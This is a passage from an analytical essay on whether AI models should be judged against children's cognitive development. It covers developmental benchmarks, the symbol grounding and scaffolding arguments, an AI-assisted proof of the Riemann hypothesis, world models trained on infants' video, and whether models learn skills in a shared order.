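Models A and B are equally accurate, but only Model A makes the children's mistakes. Model C is always right and therefore unlike the children. Its divergence would be infinite, since *m* is zero for three of the options, so Tan and colleagues add 10⁻¹² to every share. The result depends heavily on this number, and adding 0.001 instead would reduce Model C's divergence from 10.1 to 1.8. Many zeros also occur by chance, because each question has only ten answers. A model that chooses an option 5 per cent of the time will not choose it in any of the ten answers about 60 per cent of the time, and *D* is then calculated as if the model never chose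 that option.

Tan and colleagues calculated the divergence separately for children of different abilities. On mathematics, sentences and theory of mind, the largest models were closest to the more able children and the smallest models to the less able ones, who were often younger. Tan and colleagues conclude that small models can match the errors of lower-ability children. On vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model than on its size.

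Young children and small models both guess a lot, which would explain this result more simply than the idea that models develop as children do. Suppose that, on a question with four options, 40 per cent of less able children choose the right answer and 25, 20 and 15 per cent choose the wrong ones, while more able children split 90, 5, 3 and 2. A program that guesses at random has a divergence of only 0.07 from the first group and 0.96 from the second, so it would look like a young child although it has learned nothing. The mental rotation results fit this explanation, since the models were at chance but their divergence from the children was fairly low. To show that a small model shares children's misunderstandings, researchers would need to compare it with a hypothetical model that is equally accurate but spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong answers.

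### Visual analogies and models trained on infants' experience

A test can also separate the steps of a problem to find out where a model goes wrong. KiVA, a set of visual analogies by Eunice Yiu, Alison Gopnik and others, does this with tasks that children aged three to five can attempt. The child or model sees an everyday object before and after a change, such as one toy becoming two, and has to say first what changed (the number), then how it changed (one more), and finally what the same change would do to a different object. The models tested, including GPT-4V and o1, were fairly good at the first step but had trouble with the second and third, particularly when the change involved number, rotation or reflection. Children did better at all three steps. Those models are now old, but the design is still useful because a single score for the final answer wouldn't show that the trouble began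 with working out how the object had changed.

In all these studies, the models have trained on far more pictures and text than a child ever encounters. Other researchers train models on recordings of what infants see and hear. BabyVLM, by Shengao Wang and colleagues, and its successor BabyVLM-V2 combine this training with tests based on the NIH Baby Toolbox, which psychologists use with children from 1 to 42 months old. This approach comes closer to testing the route claim than BabyVision does, because it fixes both a model's starting experience and the questions it must answer. But Tan and colleagues note that BabyVLM's developers had limited access to the toolbox's materials and data, so they could not compare the model's answers directly with children's. LEVANTE-bench includes children's answers to every task, but Tan and colleagues had no access to models trained on children's experience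 that could answer its questions.

### What a fair comparison needs

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Critics of Piaget's search task relied on this distinction, and Michael Frank, who worked on LEVANTE-bench, and Jennifer Hu have applied it to language models. They found that extra test demands, such as having to produce an answer instead of choosing between two, lower the scores of small models more than those of large ones. A small model can therefore fail a demanding test even if it has the ability being tested.

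In LEVANTE-bench's trials of different prompts, one very small model's vocabulary score ranged from 48 to 84 per cent. Telling models that they were experts raised one model's matrix reasoning score by about 13 points but lowered the score of a smaller model from the same family by about 20. Tan and colleagues chose a short, plain prompt that worked reasonably well even for the model it suited least. They acknowledge that particular models might have scored higher with a different prompt.

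A fair test therefore has to instruct children and models differently, for example through a friendly experimenter for a five-year-old and a written prompt for a model. A reasonable aim is for both to understand the task, which testers can check with a few very easy practice questions. Any help with the answer itself should be the same for both. In BabyVision, the later models could run programs, but neither the children nor the adults had a computer, so Claude Fable 5's 90.5 per cent and the adults' 94.1 per cent aren't quite comparable.

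The questions should also be new to both the children and the models. LEVANTE's are on a public website, and although the licence forbids commercial use, Tan and colleagues accept that some models may have trained on them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested the effect of familiarity by giving people and GPT models puzzles about sequences of letters, first with the ordinary alphabet and then with letters in an unfamiliar order. People did well on both, but the models' scores fell sharply on the second kind. A model that has trained on LEVANTE's answers may have an advantage over a child who has never taken the test, and altering the questions as Mitchell and Lewis did is one of the few ways to find out how much the training helped.

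The comparison also depends on which children were tested. BabyVision's children all came from a single school population, and Chen and colleagues warn that children elsewhere might score differently. LEVANTE has children from three countries, but its organisers advise against comparing the countries' scores, because one group took the tests in classrooms, another at home and the third in a laboratory. Anyone who claims that a model is at the level of a seven-year-old therefore needs to specify which seven-year-olds and where they were tested.

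Most developmental benchmarks publish only average scores, which can show that a model matches seven-year-olds overall but not whether it does well on the questions those children find easy. LEVANTE provides each child's answer to each question, so researchers can test this. The evidence so far suggests that a model with a matching average often won't do well on those questions.

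## Whether early abilities must come first

When a model fails a benchmark task that children pass, the result doesn't show whether the failure will hold the model back. According to the prerequisite claim, it will, because early childhood abilities have to come first. The claim rests mainly on two arguments, one about how words get their meaning and one about how children learn.

### The grounding argument

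In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad explained the symbol grounding problem by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner could look up a word, then every word in its definition, and never find out what any of them refers to. Harnad proposed that some words have to be connected to things the learner perceives. The grounding argument applies this to AI. If words get their meaning from perception and action, and a model trained only on text has neither, then it can't know what its words mean.

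*Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2023) illustrates the problem with an invented dictionary entry for "alpine pear", a sweet fruit from copper-covered trees that grow among the clouds over Switzerland. A reader who knows how the world works will reject the entry, and Stefik and Price argue that AI systems without perception lack this knowledge. But a model trained on thousands of descriptions of trees can also infer that trees don't grow in clouds.

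Researchers have argued about this for more than thirty years. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews both sides. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, so text can teach much of it. William Merrill and colleagues proved that a learner can reproduce meanings from the assertions in a text if each expression has the same value everywhere, as "2 + 3" does. If the value can change with the context, as with "it is raining here", the task may be impossible for any program. Everyday language is full of such expressions, but a worst-case proof doesn't establish how well a model will do on ordinary sentences.

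People born blind learn about the appearance of animals from language, and what they learn mostly agrees with what sighted people know, except about colour. This is some evidence that language can teach a lot about how things look, although blind people also have touch and can move around, which a text-only model can't.

Xie and Alanwar conclude that text contains the relations between words but not the perceptual content behind them, so a model without senses has to infer that content. If they are right, models should have gaps in whatever people rarely put into words, such as the exact curve of an edge. Such gaps would not be enough to show that early abilities must come first. The grounding argument is also weaker against multimodal models, which learn from pictures as well as text, though most of them don't learn by acting.

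### The scaffolding argument

The second argument is based on how children build each skill on earlier ones. Stefik and Price describe how babies learn to push themselves up, sit, crawl and stand before they walk. The psychologist Susan Carey has studied how children develop the concept of whole numbers from simpler abilities they are born with. Stefik and Price propose that language also builds on earlier abilities. They hypothesize that to acquire language, machines need the same core abilities as people and similarly rich physical and social experience.

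Evidence from children is hard to apply to machines, because some of the order in which children learn may come from limits that machines don't share. A young child can't yet hold a book and hears only a few hours of speech each day. People generally talk before they read, but language models learned written language without learning to talk first.

A skill may also be necessary for learning something but not for doing it afterwards. Disabling an early ability in a trained network would therefore test only whether the network still uses it. To find out whether the network needed it for learning, researchers would have to prevent the ability from developing.

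Research on brain damage also leaves open whether a system trained on language can think. People with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about other people's minds. Xie and Alanwar take this as evidence that language is a means of communication rather than where thinking happens. But these patients lost language as adults, after it had helped them learn, and studying them doesn't show what else a network can learn from text.

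### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Systems trained mainly on text have since done expert work that the prerequisite claim would make seem unlikely. The most striking example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes his statement that he discovered it "working with Claude", the company's language model.

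The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The checks took about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs confirmed that the reasoning was valid. Two more tools confirmed that the theorem was the standard statement of the hypothesis and not a weaker one with the same name.

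Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together, so it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. Alpöge says that he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as the latest in six months of such results, including OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem in September and its release of hundreds of results at once in October.

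Leading models were still failing some childhood tasks at about the same time. Gemini 4 Argon did no better than guessing at following a ball under three cups by sound, and GPT-6 Astra scored well below people on IntPhys 2. But Alpöge used a different model, a version of Claude, and if it already had most childhood abilities, the proof would be no evidence against the prerequisite claim. Gemini 3 Pro is a less spectacular but clearer example, because the same model did very well on university-level questions but scored about half as high as adults on BabyVision.

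These results are strong evidence that a machine can become very good at abstract reasoning while some early abilities remain weak. They don't refute the full claim that early abilities are a prerequisite for general intelligence.

### How defenders can reply

One reply is that the models are brittle. Stefik and Price object that generative models make strange mistakes and don't notice them. Xie and Alanwar measured one kind of mistake by giving six multimodal models pictures and text that disagreed. An ideal observer would rely more on whichever source was more reliable. The models' answers shifted in the right direction, but only by 11 to 82 per cent of the ideal amount, and many copied the text.

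Brittleness is a good reason to check a model's work, but a weaker reason to think the model can't do expert work at all, since the proof checker Lean can reject a bad step in a proof whatever caused it. The reply supports the diagnostic claim more than the prerequisite claim.

Defenders can also point to robots, since proving a theorem doesn't require a body. In Anthropic's tests, language models did very badly when they had to steer a robot arm movement by movement. Xie and Alanwar found a different weakness in robot policies, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. One policy carried out the instruction in 97 per cent of trials when nothing else in the scene indicated the task, but when the layout also indicated the task, it ignored a changed instruction every time. A second kind of policy followed the changed instruction in 28 per cent of trials and completed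 neither task in 42 per cent.

These failures are serious for anyone who wants a useful robot. But the first policy had learned a shortcut of identifying the task from the layout alone, which had been enough in training. More varied training scenes might have prevented that, but it is not obvious that a better grasp of hidden objects or solidity would have.

The remaining reply is that mathematics is too narrow to count as general intelligence. Williams suggests that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, because skill in mathematics and coding may not extend far beyond them. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the proof as general intelligence, but it becomes less convincing as the same models get better at more kinds of work.

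Some researchers define general intelligence so that no text system can have it. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, argue that a general system must act in a changing physical and social environment. They list five features that it needs:

- It can handle an unlimited number of tasks.
- It sets tasks for itself.
- Its values align with human ones.
- It understands causes.
- It is embodied, in a physical or virtual form.

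In one example, a household AI finds a crying baby on the floor and has to decide what to do without being asked.

The argument for unlimited tasks is that if 100 tasks aren't enough to make a system general, 101 can't be either, so no finite number is enough. This reasoning fails because it would also show that no number of grains makes a heap. Wanting tasks that nobody specified in advance is still reasonable, since people cope with those every day. But if a text system fails only because the definition of general intelligence requires embodiment, its failure is not evidence that childhood abilities have to come first.

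### Whether low childhood scores predict failures in use

If the diagnostic claim is true, models that do badly on childhood tasks should fail more often in real use than their text scores suggest. No study seems to have tested this. Researchers could collect both scores and a record of failures for a few dozen models and fit an equation such as

failure rate = *a* − *b* × text score − *c* × childhood score

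If *c* is close to zero, the childhood tasks add almost nothing to what the text score predicts. If *c* is 0.2, and two models both score 90 on text but score 50 and 90 on childhood tasks, the first would fail 8 percentage points more often, which a company choosing between them would want to know. The equation should also include an ordinary vision score, because a model with poor vision will do badly at both childhood puzzles and practical work with pictures.

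The closest existing evidence is indirect. Scores on most of CoreCognition's abilities predicted scores on other benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't directly measure failures in use. Stefik and Price describe a self-driving car in San Francisco that ignored police and firefighters who shouted and waved at it, until they disabled it. A young child would have understood that something was wrong. But nobody had given the car a child's test, so the incident doesn't show that such a test would have predicted the problem.

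The best scores on BabyVision rose so much in six months that it is possible to check this. If the benchmark measures something that matters in practice, the newer models should also make far fewer mistakes when they read diagrams or inspect photographs of equipment. If they don't, the higher scores probably came from using programs to solve the puzzles.

The predictions probably also depend on the job. Losing track of a ball under a cup may be a sign that a system would do poorly as a warehouse robot, but it is evidently weak evidence of whether a model can help prove a theorem.

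### Raising a machine like a child

Stefik and Price make the most detailed case for the route claim, that developers should build childhood abilities first. They want developers to start with a system that has some innate abilities, let it learn by acting on the world, and then let it learn from people by imitation, teaching and reading. Their paper follows this path through six groups of abilities. The table gives their view of the state of research in 2023.

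| Abilities | State of the research |
|---|---|
| Perceiving and handling objects | Robots had learned some of these abilities |
| Goals and plans with several steps | Computer models existed but lacked the richness of deep learning |
| Curiosity | Computer models existed and suited the approach |
| Imitation | Computer models existed but needed adapting |
| Imagination, coordination and play | Needed further research |
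| Language and reading | Robots had learned some words and very simple grammar |

Progress generally stopped after the third row, at what Stefik and Price call the Speaking Gap. Children cross it between about two and three, when they begin to use speech for their own purposes. One earlier project, CELL, learned the names of a few toys but no verbs or grammar. Another, ITALK, used a child-sized robot called iCub, which learned words for objects from a human tutor, then words for actions and properties, and finally some simple grammar.

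Stefik and Price think the robots stopped there because they had almost nothing to talk about. Children use speech to take turns, agree on the rules of a game and show each other how to do things, but the robots in these experiments played alone. Stefik and Price suggest letting robots play with people and with one another, in places like a children's museum in Tacoma where visitors float toys through a series of water trays. Training one robot this way would be slow and expensive, but developers could copy what it had learned into many others.

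The second barrier, the Reading Gap, is learning skilfully and sceptically from written sources. A child learns from stories and playmates that people sometimes say false things for their own reasons, and later uses that knowledge to judge what to trust in a book. By 2023, no developmental system had come close to this stage.

By then, language models had read much of the Web without going through any of the earlier stages. Stefik and Price reply that this isn't reading in their sense, because the models don't know where a piece of information came from or whether to trust it. Judging sources is indeed a separate skill, but the models' language was already far beyond that of a two-year-old, the level at which the developmental projects stopped. This is strong evidence that text was the faster route to language under the conditions of the time.

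The success of language models doesn't settle which route is better when resources are equal. Companies have spent far more on language models than anyone has spent on robots designed to develop as children do, and they had huge quantities of text to train the models on. Stefik and Price themselves accept that the mainstream approach may be best for near-term commercial uses.

### World models trained on children's experience

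Another version of the claim that early abilities must come first starts with prediction and doesn't involve raising a robot like a child. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a system built around a world model, which would learn to predict the world at several levels of detail. The system would use these predictions to plan its actions, and would have motives of its own. LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He attributes this to what the teenager already knows about how the physical world behaves, mostly from watching it. A system without this knowledge has to learn it from far more examples of driving.

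V-JEPA, which came out of this programme, has mixed results on intuitive physics. The best recent evidence for learning from little data comes from a different design. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children, equivalent to about three months of waking life.

The network receives one frame of video and a random tenth of the patches in a later frame, taken less than half a second after the first. It has to predict the rest of the later frame. The visible patches are too few to show what everything looks like, so the network has to take appearance from the first frame and use the patches to infer what has moved.

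The researchers can then use the trained network for several visual tasks without training it further. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they shift one small patch of the cup in the input and compare the network's predictions with and without the shift. The pixels that move with the patch belong to the cup. The network can also judge depth by comparing the views from two cameras, because near things shift more between the views than distant ones.

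This model was over 90 per cent accurate at identifying which of two points was farther away. It was also close to perfect on most parts of a new physics test, in which a hand moves one or two objects. For instance, it could predict what happens to an object when the hand moves whatever is supporting it. V-JEPA 2 did about as well after its usual training on far more video, but a version trained on the children's video did not. Aw and colleagues also trained their model on 132 hours of video from a single child, and it did nearly as well on most tasks.

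Earlier head-camera models had done poorly on physics tests, and it was unclear whether the children's video was the cause. The new result suggests that the video contains enough information for some physical predictions, if the network is suited to it. But the test is lenient, because a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than the first frame was. The test also covers only very short events and leaves out object permanence, because the model processes just two frames at a time.

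The result supports part of the route claim, that a machine can learn some early abilities from a childlike amount of experience. Aw and colleagues didn't test the other part, that these abilities then make language or planning easier to learn. *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer, because its infant-style training includes language as well as video. A direct test would continue training such a model on text and compare it with a model of the same size that had started with text.

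### Tests arranged by age or stage

Several groups have turned the developmental idea into a sequence of tests. In 2009 Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj proposed AGI (artificial general intelligence) Preschool, a virtual nursery school where an AI would learn and show skills such as talking, moving objects and getting on with others. *Paper Summary*, a blog review of the proposal, lists some tasks that are demanding for a preschooler, including analysing how a machine works, reviewing a piece of music and creating a mime. The review objects that the tests assume the AI can already communicate, although learning to do so is the main challenge, and recommends starting with the first 24 months of life.

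Goertzel also contributed to a broader plan that grew out of a workshop in Tennessee that year. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) mapped abilities along two axes. One follows Piaget's stages, which concern the individual child. The other follows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised what children learn with help from other people and from the tools of their culture. Adams and colleagues placed seven test scenarios on this map, ranging from infancy towards adulthood.

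They deliberately drew no fixed routes between the scenarios, because research groups started from different places. Their map therefore doesn't imply that early abilities must come first. A group could reach an adult milestone without first reaching the childhood ones, as language models arguably have in mathematics.

The Tong Test has five levels and takes place in a virtual world that can keep generating new tasks. Some of the same researchers have since proposed a successor with a stricter order in *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026). It has three phases. The general phase covers abilities that children develop from birth to age six, the specialised phase covers fields such as mathematics and Go, and the applicable phase covers real-world work. The researchers recommend reaching a threshold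 in the general phase before developing specialised skills, though they expect general and specialised abilities to improve each other afterwards.

The first phase used a simulated home with eight tasks for five- and six-year-olds, such as packing a suitcase, tidying a desk and solving a puzzle. People can do the same tasks in virtual reality, so their results can be compared directly with the models' results. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, attempted each task 10 to 15 times. The models scored around 30 out of 100 on simpler tasks, such as working out what a button does, and struggled with puzzles and cleaning a room. They did better on tasks that depended mostly on language, such as choosing a gift.

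All four models are now old, and some of their failures may come from the extra software they needed to see and move in the simulated home. The results also can't show that the recommended order is right, because the researchers didn't compare systems that had followed it with systems that hadn't.

### Measures based on adults

Other researchers define general intelligence by what adults can do, regardless of the order in which adults learn it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split this standard into ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, reading and writing, long-term memory, and visual processing, and left out physical skills such as dexterity.

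In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson argued that human-level AI would mean being able to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. Adams and colleagues adopted this adult goal but based their roadmap to it on childhood. Nilsson also favoured a developmental method, starting with a system that had limited built-in abilities and could learn any of thousands of jobs.

A system that proves theorems and writes software but can't tidy a desk hasn't completed the first phase in the framework of the Tong Test's successor. On the measure by Hendrycks and colleagues, it would get full marks for mathematics. It would lose marks if it failed to tidy because it couldn't understand the scene, but not if it was merely clumsy. On Nilsson's measure, its score would depend on how many jobs require that kind of physical work.

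Paid work is the best of these measures for testing the prerequisite claim because it doesn't assume the answer. An employer can judge a plumber by whether the pipes stop leaking, without checking whether the plumber represents hidden objects as infants do. On this measure, the claim becomes a prediction that no system will automate most jobs unless it has early childhood abilities. That is plausible for plumbing and childcare, which involve objects and people in unfamiliar places, but much less plausible for jobs that consist mainly of text and numbers.

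### Whether machines learn in a shared order

If later abilities depended on earlier ones, different machines should acquire them in roughly the same order. A stronger, informal conjecture is that AI might follow the same milestones as people and other animals, at least up to general intelligence. Observers could then estimate how close AI was to general intelligence from the latest milestone it had passed. The conjecture's proposer later became less confident in it, because the order probably depends on the kind of training data, and most progress was coming from language models rather than agents that learn by moving around simulated worlds.

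There is good evidence that language models learn simple text tasks in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models at about twenty points during training on 91 tasks, ranging from copying a word to translation and arithmetic. They recorded when each model's accuracy on a task first passed a fixed level, such as 80 per cent, and compared the orders across models. The average correlation between two models was 0.81, where 1 means the same order. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic came late. The order was similar even for models trained on very different mixtures of code and ordinary text.

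Some of the tasks combined two simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned the combined task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it learned the combined task before one part, and in 3 cases before both. The expected order therefore failed in more than a quarter of cases, even though these tasks were built to depend on simpler ones. Noise may explain some of the exceptions, since the researchers tested each model only at intervals. A model may also be able to learn the whole task directly.

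The agreement between models also depends on how one defines learning a task. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a certain fraction of its own best score, instead of a fixed level, the correlations dropped substantially. They prefer the fixed level because a weak model can get close to its own best score while still doing the task badly. That is reasonable, but a result that holds under only one definition is less secure.

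A shared order of learning may still differ from children's, and none of these tasks tests understanding of hidden objects or other people's goals. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports some parallels with children's language. During training, models' internal representations first resemble language features found in children's brains and later resemble features found only in adults' brains. The review also cites models that produced more complex language when researchers asked them to speak as older children. This second finding is weak evidence about development, because a trained model can imitate a four-year-old without having gone through a similar stage during training.

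Even a close match with the order in which children learn could have a simple cause. *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025) warns that an apparent developmental order may come from the order of the training data. If a developer puts simple texts first, the model will probably learn simple skills first. Some skills may also come early because they are easy or because examples are common, even if later skills don't depend on them.

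The model by Aw and colleagues is an example of real dependence between abilities. They report that its abilities emerged in stages, and they calculate depth and the outlines of objects from its estimates of motion. The motion estimates have to be reasonably good before the depth judgements can be. But the researchers designed this dependence into their method, and another network might judge depth from a single still picture.

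Training experiments could separate these explanations. *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (2025) suggests tracking when a vision model becomes sensitive to shapes and when to transformations such as rotation, then comparing the order with children's. It also points out that researchers can withhold one kind of experience from a model, which would be unethical with a child. Researchers could train several copies of a multimodal model on the same material in different orders, and remove from one copy's training, as far as possible, any film in which an object disappears behind another. If that copy never learned object permanence but learned to plan and reason as well as the others, those later abilities would not depend on object permanence.
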